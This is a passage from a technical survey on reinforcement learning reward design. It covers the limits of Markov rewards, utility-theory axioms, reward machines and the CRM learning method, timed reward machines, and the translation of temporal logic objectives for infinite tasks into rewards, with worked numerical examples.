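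Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their basic environment had four states and three actions, and they varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the number and variety of acceptable policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets of policies do not represent what people typically want from agents, so these shares do not measure how often designers will face the problem. The results do show that the problem is not limited to specially constructed cases.

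In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies never steer towards it or risk slipping into it, and they rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning with the computed reward quickly settled on one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close, but a small difference remained. The computed reward was expected to do better, since it was built from the accepted policies.

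A reward that expresses a task in one environment may also fail to express the same task in another. Suppose an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and should always take a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2. In one environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state, so an agent that does this ends up in state 1 and stays there. A reward of +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 expresses the task. In another environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so the agent ends up in state 2 and the rewards must be reversed. No single reward on states therefore works in both environments. Rewarding the actions themselves would work in this example, and the proof covers only rewards on states, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions.

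### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

How much a Markov reward can express depends heavily on how a task is defined. If a task is just one desired deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists, such as +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, instead define a task as a complete ranking of policies. They do so because a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Some driving rewards fail to do this and rank a car that crashes halfway above a parked one. With tasks defined as rankings, Skalse and Abate found that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks in three broad classes.

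Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if that ranking follows from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a delivery robot serves two hospital wards, and the hospital judges it by the ward it serves worse. Policy A has a return of 10 for the first ward and 0 for the second, policy B has 0 and 10, and policy C has 4 for each. The hospital prefers C, but with positive weights w₁ and w₂, C scores 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of A and B scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂). Negative weights would favour a robot that delivers nothing. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward also cannot express "safety first, and speed only to break ties" or "reach a set level of safety, then maximise speed". The search for a penalty weight in the lava experiment was an attempt to imitate a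 rule of this last type with a weighted sum.

Risk-sensitive tasks penalise gambling. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by maximising the average of a function of earnings that flattens out, such as the square root. The reliable policy then scores √5, about 2.24, and the gamble scores half of √11, about 1.66. For a single payment, the designer could set the reward to the payment's square root. This fails over a whole run because rewards are added up, and the sum of the square roots is not the square root of the sum. Payments of 9 and 16 would give a total reward of √9 + √16 = 7, but √(9 + 16) is 5.

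Skalse and Abate proved a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return under the other. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's return. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In an environment that branches like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, the designer can choose suitable rewards, but this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and those rewards do not carry over to another environment.

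Skalse and Abate introduce modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can violate this by going through a one-way door, even if it had no plan to go back. A designer who knows the building can list all the places with no way back and penalise them. The list would be wrong in a different building, and no Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Linear temporal logic cannot express it either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a run. Computation tree logic, a related logic whose formulas can also refer to paths the agent did not take, can express many requirements of this type.

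### Preferences that do reduce to a reward

Other researchers have approached the question from the opposite side and asked which preferences a reward can express. They build on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between lotteries. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
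- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In reinforcement learning the outcomes are histories, so each history h has a utility u(h). Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this already gives a reward for each transition, equal to the change it makes in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require remembering all of it, so a further axiom is needed to guarantee a Markov reward.

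Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose memorylessness, which means that the ranking of possible futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. They proved that preferences satisfy this and the other four axioms exactly when the utility has the form

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

where t is a transition, τ is the rest of the run, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. For a plain sum of rewards, with m(t) always equal to 1, the preferences must satisfy a stronger axiom, additivity. In effect, the past may not change even how strongly the person prefers one future to another.

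The multiplier acts as a discount factor that can vary between transitions. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows why this matters with the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that include jumps. With γ fixed at 0.9, rewards that give the optimal routes their correct values make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other fixed discount factor below 1 has the same problem. Pitis derives a discount that depends on the state and action and can even exceed 1, provided the future is discounted in the long run. A fixed discount factor can still make the right policy optimal, but it may rank other policies incorrectly.

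Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness with an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

for any futures A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Placing a transition in front of two futures may therefore shrink the gap between them but never reverse it. The researchers proved that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount represents them, and they formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted return. Setting it to 1 everywhere covers total and average reward, and setting it to 0 at certain transitions divides the interaction into episodes.

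The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. After a₁ in s₀, Alice prefers a₂ in s₁, and after a₂ she prefers a₁, so the earlier transition reverses her ranking of what follows. The warehouse errand violates it too. Once the robot has been to X and back to A, driving straight to E is the best way to continue, but doing so earlier would skip most of the task. Since the errand is not irrational, the fifth axiom is better understood as a condition on how much the state records than as a requirement for every sensible goal.

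The other four axioms are easier to defend as requirements of rationality, but they also exclude some goals that people have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that involve incomparable values, since completeness requires every pair of options to be comparable. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a rule allows an average of at most one violation per run. Policy A earns 5 with no violations, B earns 10 with two, and C earns nothing with none. A is preferred to B, because B breaks the rule. If a fair coin instead decides between each of them and C, the mixture of B and C averages one violation, which is allowed, and earns 5 on average, while the mixture of A and C earns only 2.5, so the preference reverses.

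### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state in these examples contains too little information. If the state includes the relevant part of the past, a reward that depended on history becomes Markov. This is useful in practice because Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that much of the history of Markov rewards has more to do with such computational advantages than with what they can express.

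For many tasks the reply works and requires little memory. In the XOR environment, the state can include the previous action, and the agent earns 1 whenever its new action is different. For "always move in the same direction", the state only has to store the first direction. The warehouse errand needs the five stages of the automaton from the first section, which makes at most 500 states on a grid of 100 cells. A reward of 1 for entering "done" is Markov in these states. A reward machine supplies this kind of memory, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

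Rewards that depend on the entire history would cover far more tasks, but the number of histories makes them impractical. With four actions, there are more than a trillion possible action sequences after 20 steps, and a table would need a separate entry for each. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. Pitis merges histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. Even then, the number of merged states may be uncountable when the environment has finitely many states.

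A finite memory also has limits. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that ordinary reward machines cannot handle tasks that require counting. For example, no finite automaton can check that a robot has delivered exactly as many boxes as it collected if the number of boxes has no upper bound. On a real robot, the memory is also only as reliable as the labelling function that updates it. If the vision system wrongly reports a visit to X, the robot will skip X and still collect its reward.

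Markov rewards can express some of the tasks that Skalse and Abate discuss if the state includes memory of the past. For example, maximising the expected square root of the return requires a state that includes the discounted total so far and the current discount. Each reward is then the increase in the square root. The total and the discount are real numbers, so the state space becomes much larger. Memory does not help with a limit on the average number of violations or with the ward that is served worse on average. Even when the reward depends on the full history, a policy's value is an average over its runs, and these objectives are not averages of that type. The agent also cannot determine from a record of the past whether it could still return to the start, because that depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms already solve some problems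 in all three classes, including lexicographic and constrained objectives, without reducing them to a single Markov reward.

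## Reward machines and temporal logic for tasks that end

The five stages of the warehouse errand are easy to list by hand. For longer tasks, it takes skill to work out which parts of the past matter, and a designer who records too much makes the state space needlessly large. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gave an algorithm that derives the necessary memory from a temporal logic formula. Reward machines, introduced in 2018, keep this memory in a small automaton that a learning agent can inspect and use.

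### Rewards that depend on history

Bacchus and colleagues worked on planning, so they assumed that the transition probabilities were known. Their model, the non-Markovian reward decision process, is an MDP whose reward function depends on the whole history so far. Because there are infinitely many histories, the designer defines the reward function with a short list of formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers attached to the formulas that are true of the history so far.

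The formulas look backwards, since a reward at step 60 can depend only on what has happened by step 60. Past-time LTL replaces "next", "eventually" and "until" with "previously", "once" and "since". In this logic, the warehouse reward belongs to the formula

atE ∧ once(atA ∧ once atX) ∧ always-in-the-past ¬atO

The robot is at E now, was at A at some earlier point and at X before that, and has never touched an obstacle.

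Another example is a robot that should bring coffee only when somebody has asked for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out that an agent that cannot remember requests may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how frequent requests are and how large the penalty for making coffee is. Suppose that a requested coffee earns a reward of 1 and that a request is open 30% of the time. If the penalty is 0.2, each attempt earns 0.1 on average and the agent makes coffee constantly, but if the penalty is 0.4, each attempt would lose 0.1 on average and the agent never makes any.

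To write the formula, the designer must also decide what "reward the agent for reaching G" means. Bacchus and colleagues list several readings: the agent might earn the reward at every step it spends in G, only on the first visit, at every step after the first visit, or at most once every k steps. The first reading encourages the agent to stay in G, but the second does not.

Their algorithm turns such a problem into an ordinary MDP. It works out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now, and repeats this for each new condition until no more appear. It then splits each state into copies that differ in the relevant history. For example, an environment might have four states, one for each combination of P and Q, and a reward for "Q is true now and P was true two steps ago". In the two states where Q is false, the agent needs to remember only whether P held one step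 ago, because that will matter at the next step. In the two where Q is true, it must also know whether P held two steps ago. The expanded MDP therefore has 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 states. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the expanded MDP is also optimal for the original problem. However, the expanded MDP can be large, since a reward for "P was true ten steps ago" requires up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of a state.

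### What a reward machine is

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed agents that do not know the transition probabilities. The cleaner definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues gave in their follow-up has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial state u₀ in U;
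- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state and a label (the set of propositions that are true at this step) and gives the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives a Markov reward function for each machine state.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ assigns a number to each combination of machine state and label. In the general version, the reward can also depend on the details of the transition, for instance to penalize a robot for the force it applies. An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with a single state. If F is empty, the task never ends; the next section covers this case.

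This simple reward machine describes the warehouse errand:

| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is next (initial) | atX, not atO | A is next | 0 |
| A is next | atA, not atO | E is next | 0 |
| E is next | atE, not atO | done (terminal) | 1 |
| any of these three | atO | failed (terminal) | 0 |
| any of these three | anything else | no change | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts at A and completes the errand in seven moves. The machine processes the label of each move in turn:

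| Move | Label | Machine state after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | X is next | 0 |
| 2 | {} | X is next | 0 |
| 3 | {atX} | A is next | 0 |
| 4 | {} | A is next | 0 |
| 5 | {atA} | E is next | 0 |
| 6 | {} | E is next | 0 |
| 7 | {atE} | done | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Driving straight to E and staying there was the better choice under the naive rewards, but now the robot gets no reward for it, because atE has no effect while X is next. If the designer wants E off limits until the robot returns to A, they can add two transitions so that atE leads to "failed" from both "X is next" and "A is next".

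### The product MDP

Combining the environment with a reward machine gives the product MDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent takes action a in s and reaches s′, the label L(s, a, s′) determines the next machine state. The transition probabilities are therefore

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

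The reward depends only on u and the current transition, so it is Markov in these pairs. A policy can now send the robot in different directions from ⟨A, X is next⟩ and ⟨A, E is next⟩. Any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the environment with the reward machine attached. Standard algorithms therefore apply unchanged, and tabular Q-learning keeps its convergence guarantee. The program updates u after each move and gives it to the agent along with the observation, so nobody has to construct the product in advance.

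### From a formula to a machine

Few designers want to draw automata for long tasks, so Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed in *LTL and Beyond* to write the task in a logic and compile it into a reward machine. For LTLf, the compiler first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has exactly one next state for each pair of state and label, and then turns the automaton into a simple reward machine.

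One way to build the automaton is to ask, after each label, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. At the start this is the whole formula:

◇(atX ∧ ◇(atA ∧ ◇atE)) ∧ □¬atO

A label without atX or atO leaves the formula unchanged. After {atX}, the robot only has to satisfy ◇(atA ∧ ◇atE) ∧ □¬atO. After {atA}, ◇atE ∧ □¬atO remains, and after {atE}, only □¬atO. Any label with atO leaves "false", which no continuation can satisfy. These four formulas and the original are the five states of the automaton. A state is accepting if a run that stops there satisfies the original formula. The only accepting state is □¬atO, called "done".

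In the second step, the machine outputs the formula's reward whenever the automaton enters or stays in an accepting state. If the designer lists several formulas, each with its own reward, the program builds one automaton per formula and runs them side by side. The reward machine's state is the combination of their states, and its output is the sum of the rewards for the formulas whose automata accept. Camacho and colleagues proved that this machine gives exactly the rewards that the formulas define. Automata with 5, 4 and 3 states need at most 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 machine states. A single formula can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although compilers often produce much smaller automata in practice.

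The same second step works for past-time LTL, regular expressions, and parts of the specification language TLA+ and the agent programming language Golog, because programs can translate all of these into finite automata. A learning method written for reward machines therefore works with all of them. Reward machines cannot express tasks that need unbounded counting, so *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends them with a stack as memory.

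### When to pay the reward

In the hand-written machine for the warehouse, "done" ends the episode, but in the compiled one the run continues. Since the history still satisfies the formula, the robot earns 1 again at every step until the episode ends or it touches an obstacle. In an example where a robot brings coffee to an office, Camacho and colleagues prevent such repeated rewards by adding a clause to the formula. The clause requires that, once the robot has the coffee, it is at the office only at the final step.

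The timing of the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps. A fast route finishes the errand at step 60 with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits an obstacle, while a slow route always finishes at step 100. The slow route is better by the specification, but two ways of timing the reward favour the fast one. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from completion onwards, without a discount, the expected return is 0.9 × 141, or about 127, for the fast route and 101 for the slow one. If it gives a reward of 1 only once, on completion, with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are about 0.50 and 0.37.

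For tasks with a fixed horizon, the first section's reward, given only at the last step, avoids this problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that it works even with a discount. The discount reduces the value of every success by the same factor, so the routes in the example are worth 0.9 and 1 times that factor. This is an optimality-preserving translation, meaning that every reward-optimal policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. The guarantees of finite-horizon reinforcement learning therefore carry over. A single undiscounted reward on completion would also work for the errand, provided the episode ends there.

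With a fixed horizon, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. A robot with ten steps left may have to risk the narrow aisle, whereas one with a hundred can go around it. The state must therefore include a step counter as well as the machine state.

### One real move, several lessons

An agent rewarded only for success gets almost no information from the reward until it first succeeds. Reinforcement learning programs usually treat the reward function as a black box that returns a number. But Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that someone had to program that function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

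Their method of counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses the fact that the machine state has no influence on how the robot moves. Suppose that the robot blunders into E while X is still next. For this one move, the program can compute what the machine would have done in each of its non-terminal states:

- in "X is next", stay there and pay 0;
- in "A is next", stay there and pay 0;
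- in "E is next", go to "done" and pay 1.

The agent learns from all three examples, so it learns something about how to finish the errand even though it has never been to X. This will be useful once it has learned to do the first two legs.

CRM requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. Each invented example has the same probability as in the product MDP, so tabular Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy. The 2018 version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), kept a separate table or neural network for each machine state. The two methods perform identical updates when they use tables, but with neural networks CRM can use a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input, which makes it much easier to program.

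In the hierarchical variant, the agent learns a sub-policy, called an option, for each edge of the machine, with the goal of triggering that transition as soon as possible. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state. If edges to "failed" and edges that lead back to the same state are left out, the warehouse machine has three options: go to X, return to A and go to E. The agent can train all three at once from the same moves, and each is simpler than the whole errand.

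However, each option is learned without regard to what comes after it. Suppose an office has two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the desk where the coffee should go, and the other is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the desk. The option "get coffee" goes to the nearer machine, for a total of 15 steps, although the route through the other machine takes only 9. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, because getting coffee from either machine follows the same edge of the reward machine. The hierarchical method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even when it stores values in tables and has unlimited experience.

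A program can also derive shaping rewards from the reward machine by estimating how much reward the agent can still earn from each machine state. A later section explains this technique and related ones, including those that represent a task as a graph of subtasks.

### The experiments of 2018 to 2022

The early tests used small simulated worlds, with reward machines written by hand and labels that were always correct. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with Q-learning on the product and with two hierarchical methods. The first world was an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee to a desk without stepping on decorations. QRM soon performed all four optimally, while the hierarchical methods settled on suboptimal policies and Q-learning had not found an optimal one when training ended. QRM also did best on ten crafting tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft. In the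 third world, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Because positions and speeds in this world are real numbers, all the methods used neural networks. This meant QRM had no guarantee of convergence, but it still clearly outperformed the others.

In a follow-up, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM and a hierarchical method that takes its options directly from the reward machine. Both outperformed learning on the product alone in every experiment. The hierarchical method usually learned faster at first, but CRM found the best final policy in all but one experiment. The advantage over the product alone was larger when the agent had to learn several tasks at once, because it could use each move to learn about all of them.

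The clearest contrast came from two tasks for a simulated running robot with six joints. In the first, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for force. It completed 9 laps on average with CRM and about 6 with the hierarchical method. The hierarchical method's options made the robot run at full speed until it reached each point, so it overshot before turning, whereas CRM taught it to brake in time. The standard deep learning algorithm, trained on the product alone, did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

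The second task was designed to suit the hierarchical method. The robot had to pass through four intermediate points to reach a distant one, and it received a reward only at the final point. CRM helps when an agent happens to solve one stage while attempting another, which rarely happens on a straight track. CRM reached the end in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. The hierarchical method, which gives its options a bonus for each intermediate point, took fewer than 90 steps.

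Both methods need less experience but more computation. With ten ball-touching tasks learned together, training took 3.1 hours on the product alone, 23.4 hours with CRM and 37.1 hours with the hierarchical method, because every move produced examples for every machine state or edge of every task. With a single task, the times were 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 hours. The extra computation is worthwhile if real experience is hard to collect, as it is on a physical robot, but less attractive if the simulator is fast.

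### Learning the machine from traces

Sometimes an agent's rewards depend on history, but nobody has written down the rule. The rewards may come from existing code or from a person who recognises success. An algorithm can then learn a reward machine from traces, which are sequences of labels with the reward received at each step. It usually looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every trace.

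Suppose the warehouse agent has recorded three traces. The trace {atX}, {atA}, {atE} ended with a reward of 1, while {atE} alone and {atX}, {atE} gave no reward. A machine with one state cannot fit these traces, because it would have to give the same reward for {atE} every time. A two-state machine fits them if it changes state at atA and rewards atE only after that. This machine is still wrong, because it does not require a visit to X. An agent trained on it will eventually return to A without visiting X, drive to E and receive 0 where the machine predicted 1. Fitting this fourth trace as well requires at least three states, so the algorithm must find a new machine.

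Alternating in this way between learning a policy and repairing the machine is common. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* combined the classical learning algorithms Q-learning and R-max with algorithms for learning automata. Other researchers have learned machines to give an agent memory when it cannot observe the full state.

A learned reward machine gives the agent memory and makes methods such as CRM available. Someone must still specify the task, because the rewards in the traces must already be right. The machine's accuracy also depends on what the traces cover. If the agent never skips X, it can't learn from its data that X matters.

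The labels also have to be right. The methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues surveyed all assumed a correct labelling function, and the survey described learning the labels and the machine together as an open problem. Even when the machine is known, a faulty detector makes its current state uncertain. If the vision system reports X with 90% reliability, the robot may be in "A is next" or still in "X is next". *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses learning a machine from traces that contain such errors.

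### Timed reward machines

An ordinary reward machine records the order of events but not how long they take. If the warehouse robot must stand at X for three steps while a worker loads it, the designer can add a machine state for each step of waiting. This becomes unwieldy when deadlines are long or overlap, and it fails if time is continuous. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds clocks to reward machines, taken from timed automata, an established formalism in verification.

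All clocks in a timed reward machine advance together. A transition can have a guard, such as x ≥ 3 or y ≤ 60, and the machine takes the transition only if the clocks satisfy the guard. A transition can also reset clocks to zero. For the loading rule, clock x resets when the robot arrives at X, and the transition to "A is next" has the guard x ≥ 3. A second clock, y, which never resets, can enforce a deadline for the whole errand. The machine can give a negative reward for time spent waiting in a state, as well as rewards for transitions.

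At each step, the agent now picks a delay d as well as an action, and waits for that long before acting. The action takes one time unit, so the Q-learning update rule discounts the future by γ^(d+1) instead of γ.

If time runs in whole units, the product MDP only has to include the clock values. Once a clock has passed the largest constant in any guard, its exact value no longer matters, so the program records only that it is past that point. This keeps the product finite, and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

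With real-valued time, there may be no optimal policy. In an example from Roy and colleagues, the agent receives rewards of 5 and then 7 if it waits for more than 0 but less than 1 time unit before its first move. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 per time unit. With γ = 0.9, a wait of 0.1 returns about 11.13, and shorter waits bring the return closer to 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3. No wait reaches 11.3, because a wait of exactly 0 violates the timing guard and leads to a return of −3.7. An agent that can wait only whole time units cannot get a positive return.

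One remedy is to divide each time unit into smaller steps, but the number of states grows quickly as the steps shrink. Roy and colleagues adapted an alternative from timed automata. Good delays tend to lie just before or just after a whole number, where a guard starts or stops being true. Their method therefore groups clock values that satisfy the same guards and lets the agent choose a whole number and a side of it, such as "just after 0". They proved that Q-learning on this finite model comes as close to the best return as desired, for episodes of bounded length and a discount factor close enough to 1.

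CRM can be extended to machines with clocks. For each real move, the program also generates examples with slightly different clock values and with delays that would have satisfied a guard, so the agent doesn't have to find suitable delays by luck.

Roy and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning on two standard toy problems, a taxi that collects a passenger and a slippery frozen lake with three goals and ten holes. The invented examples clearly raised returns and shortened episodes, in both whole-number and real-valued time. The model with sides often did better than the one with whole time units when the task required substantial delays, most visibly in a lake task that needed precise timing. The comparison also included agents using ordinary reward machines, but these agents cannot choose delays, so their lower returns are weak evidence of how good the new learning method is.

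In one taxi task with whole time units, the product had 127,500 states, but the agent visited only 910 of them and training took 50 seconds. With real-valued time, the product had more than 23 million states, and the agent visited 2,990 of them in a training run of 84 seconds. Most of the unvisited states cannot be reached from the starting position. Roy and colleagues left deep learning to future work, so it is still unknown whether the approach works with neural networks.

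Roy and colleagues also compared two rewards for the same timed taxi task. The taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and deliver the passenger within 15 more. The agent did not learn the task reliably when its only reward was 1 for completing everything, but it did when it also received a reward for each deadline met. They present this as an advantage of timed reward machines over specifications that only accept or reject a run. But the additional rewards are a form of reward shaping, and a designer could add them to an accepting automaton as well. The experiment also does not establish that these rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged, so a designer who uses them would still have to check the trained policy against the original deadlines.

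## Tasks that never end: from temporal logic to rewards

The compiled reward machines of the previous section give a reward whenever the run so far satisfies the formula. This rule does not work for the office robot from the first section, which must keep visiting two offices forever, or for a robot that must always stay safe, because no finite run can confirm success at either task. To derive rewards for such tasks, a program needs an automaton that classifies infinite runs. It must then convert the classification of a whole run into a reward for each step, which has proved much harder than building the automaton.

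### Automata for infinite runs

An automaton for finite runs accepts a run that ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no end, so whether an omega-automaton accepts it depends on which states or transitions occur infinitely often. These automata recognise the omega-regular objectives, which include every property that LTL can express.

The simplest condition is Büchi acceptance. Some transitions (or states) of the automaton count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run that uses at least one of them infinitely often. For the office patrol, two states are enough: "O₁ is next" and "O₂ is next". The transition from the second back to the first is accepting, so the robot triggers it once per round. The automaton therefore accepts a run in which the robot patrols forever, however long each round takes, but rejects one in which it breaks down after a million rounds. To add a safety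 rule, the designer sends violations to a "failed" state with no exit and no accepting transitions.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some omega-regular objectives, such as ◇□y, "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there". If every transition inside the zone were accepting, a robot that kept entering and leaving the zone would also pass. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular objective. They use pairs of sets of transitions (B, G), and accept a run if, for at least one pair, it uses transitions in G infinitely often and transitions in B only finitely often. For the yellow zone, G contains the transitions inside the zone and B contains those outside it.

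Limit-deterministic Büchi automata cover the same range without the B sets by allowing a little choice. They have an initial part without accepting transitions and a fully deterministic final part. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives the automaton for ◇□y. It waits in state 0 and can jump to the accepting state 1 at any time. After that jump, a single step outside the zone sends it to state 2, a dead end.

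The jump becomes an extra action for the agent, and by taking it the agent in effect commits to staying in the zone. If it jumps too early, it cannot undo the jump, but it can jump later in the next episode. General nondeterministic automata are unsuitable because the right choice may depend on events that have not happened yet.

### From the formula to a reward

Most methods translate the formula into an automaton and combine the automaton with the environment into a product MDP, as with reward machines. They then attach a reward to the accepting transitions and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The only new element in the product is the jump action, which changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

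In a finite product MDP, every run eventually settles, with probability 1, in an end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component in which the agent can meet the acceptance condition forever. A learning agent has to find such a component through rewards. These can mislead it, because they depend on how often accepting transitions occur, while the formula only requires that they occur infinitely often.

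### The first Rabin rewards and their repair

Sadigh and colleagues were the first to apply model-free learning, which does not estimate transition probabilities, to omega-regular objectives. In 2014 they proposed a separate reward function for each Rabin pair, with a positive reward for transitions in G and a penalty for transitions in B. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then for one of the pairs, a large enough penalty and a high enough discount factor make every optimal policy satisfy it with probability 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this with two small examples.

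In the first, four rooms form a square. The robot starts at the top left. The top right and bottom left rooms are good, and the bottom right room is forbidden. The robot can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other room in its row or the other room in its column with equal probability. The objective is to settle in either good room without ever entering the forbidden one. This is easy because the first move always ends in a good room, where the robot can rest.

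But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each good room, and each reward function uses only one pair. Under the reward for the top right room, a robot that lands at the bottom left tries again, which takes it into the forbidden room half the time. Its probability of success v satisfies v = ½ + ½ · ½ · v, so v = 2/3. The other reward function has the same problem.

The second example needs only one pair and no penalties. Voloshin and colleagues use a simplified version of it. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a place where every step visits an accepting state, and otherwise to a dead end. Let α be 0.6 and let each visit to an accepting state earn a reward of 1. The limit-average rewards are then 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns after the first move are about 50 and 60. The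 agent picks B, although A is certain to satisfy the objective.

Hahn and colleagues repaired both faults. They replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, so there was no pair to select. They also added a final state to the product MDP and redirected each accepting transition to it with a small probability 1 − ζ. The agent's only aim is to reach this state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are, so A now scores 1 and B scores 0.6.

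This makes a policy look too good if it takes some accepting transitions before getting stuck. With ζ = 0.9, a policy that takes 20 of them on the way to a dead end reaches the final state with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, although it never satisfies the objective. With ζ = 0.999 the figure is 0.02. Hahn and colleagues proved that the best policy in the modified MDP is also the best for the original objective if

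(1 − ζ) · f < δ

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before it settles, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 20 and δ is 0.1, for example, ζ must exceed 0.995. Both quantities depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy succeeds with probability 1, any ζ below 1 is correct in theory.

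They tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states and confirmed the learned success probabilities with a model checker. In one model, the agent had to choose between two chains. The first was full of accepting transitions but ended badly, while the second had none but ended well. Any ζ should work there, but when ζ was low, Q-learning still rated the chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes because their values were too close to distinguish.

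### Discounting favours the worse policy

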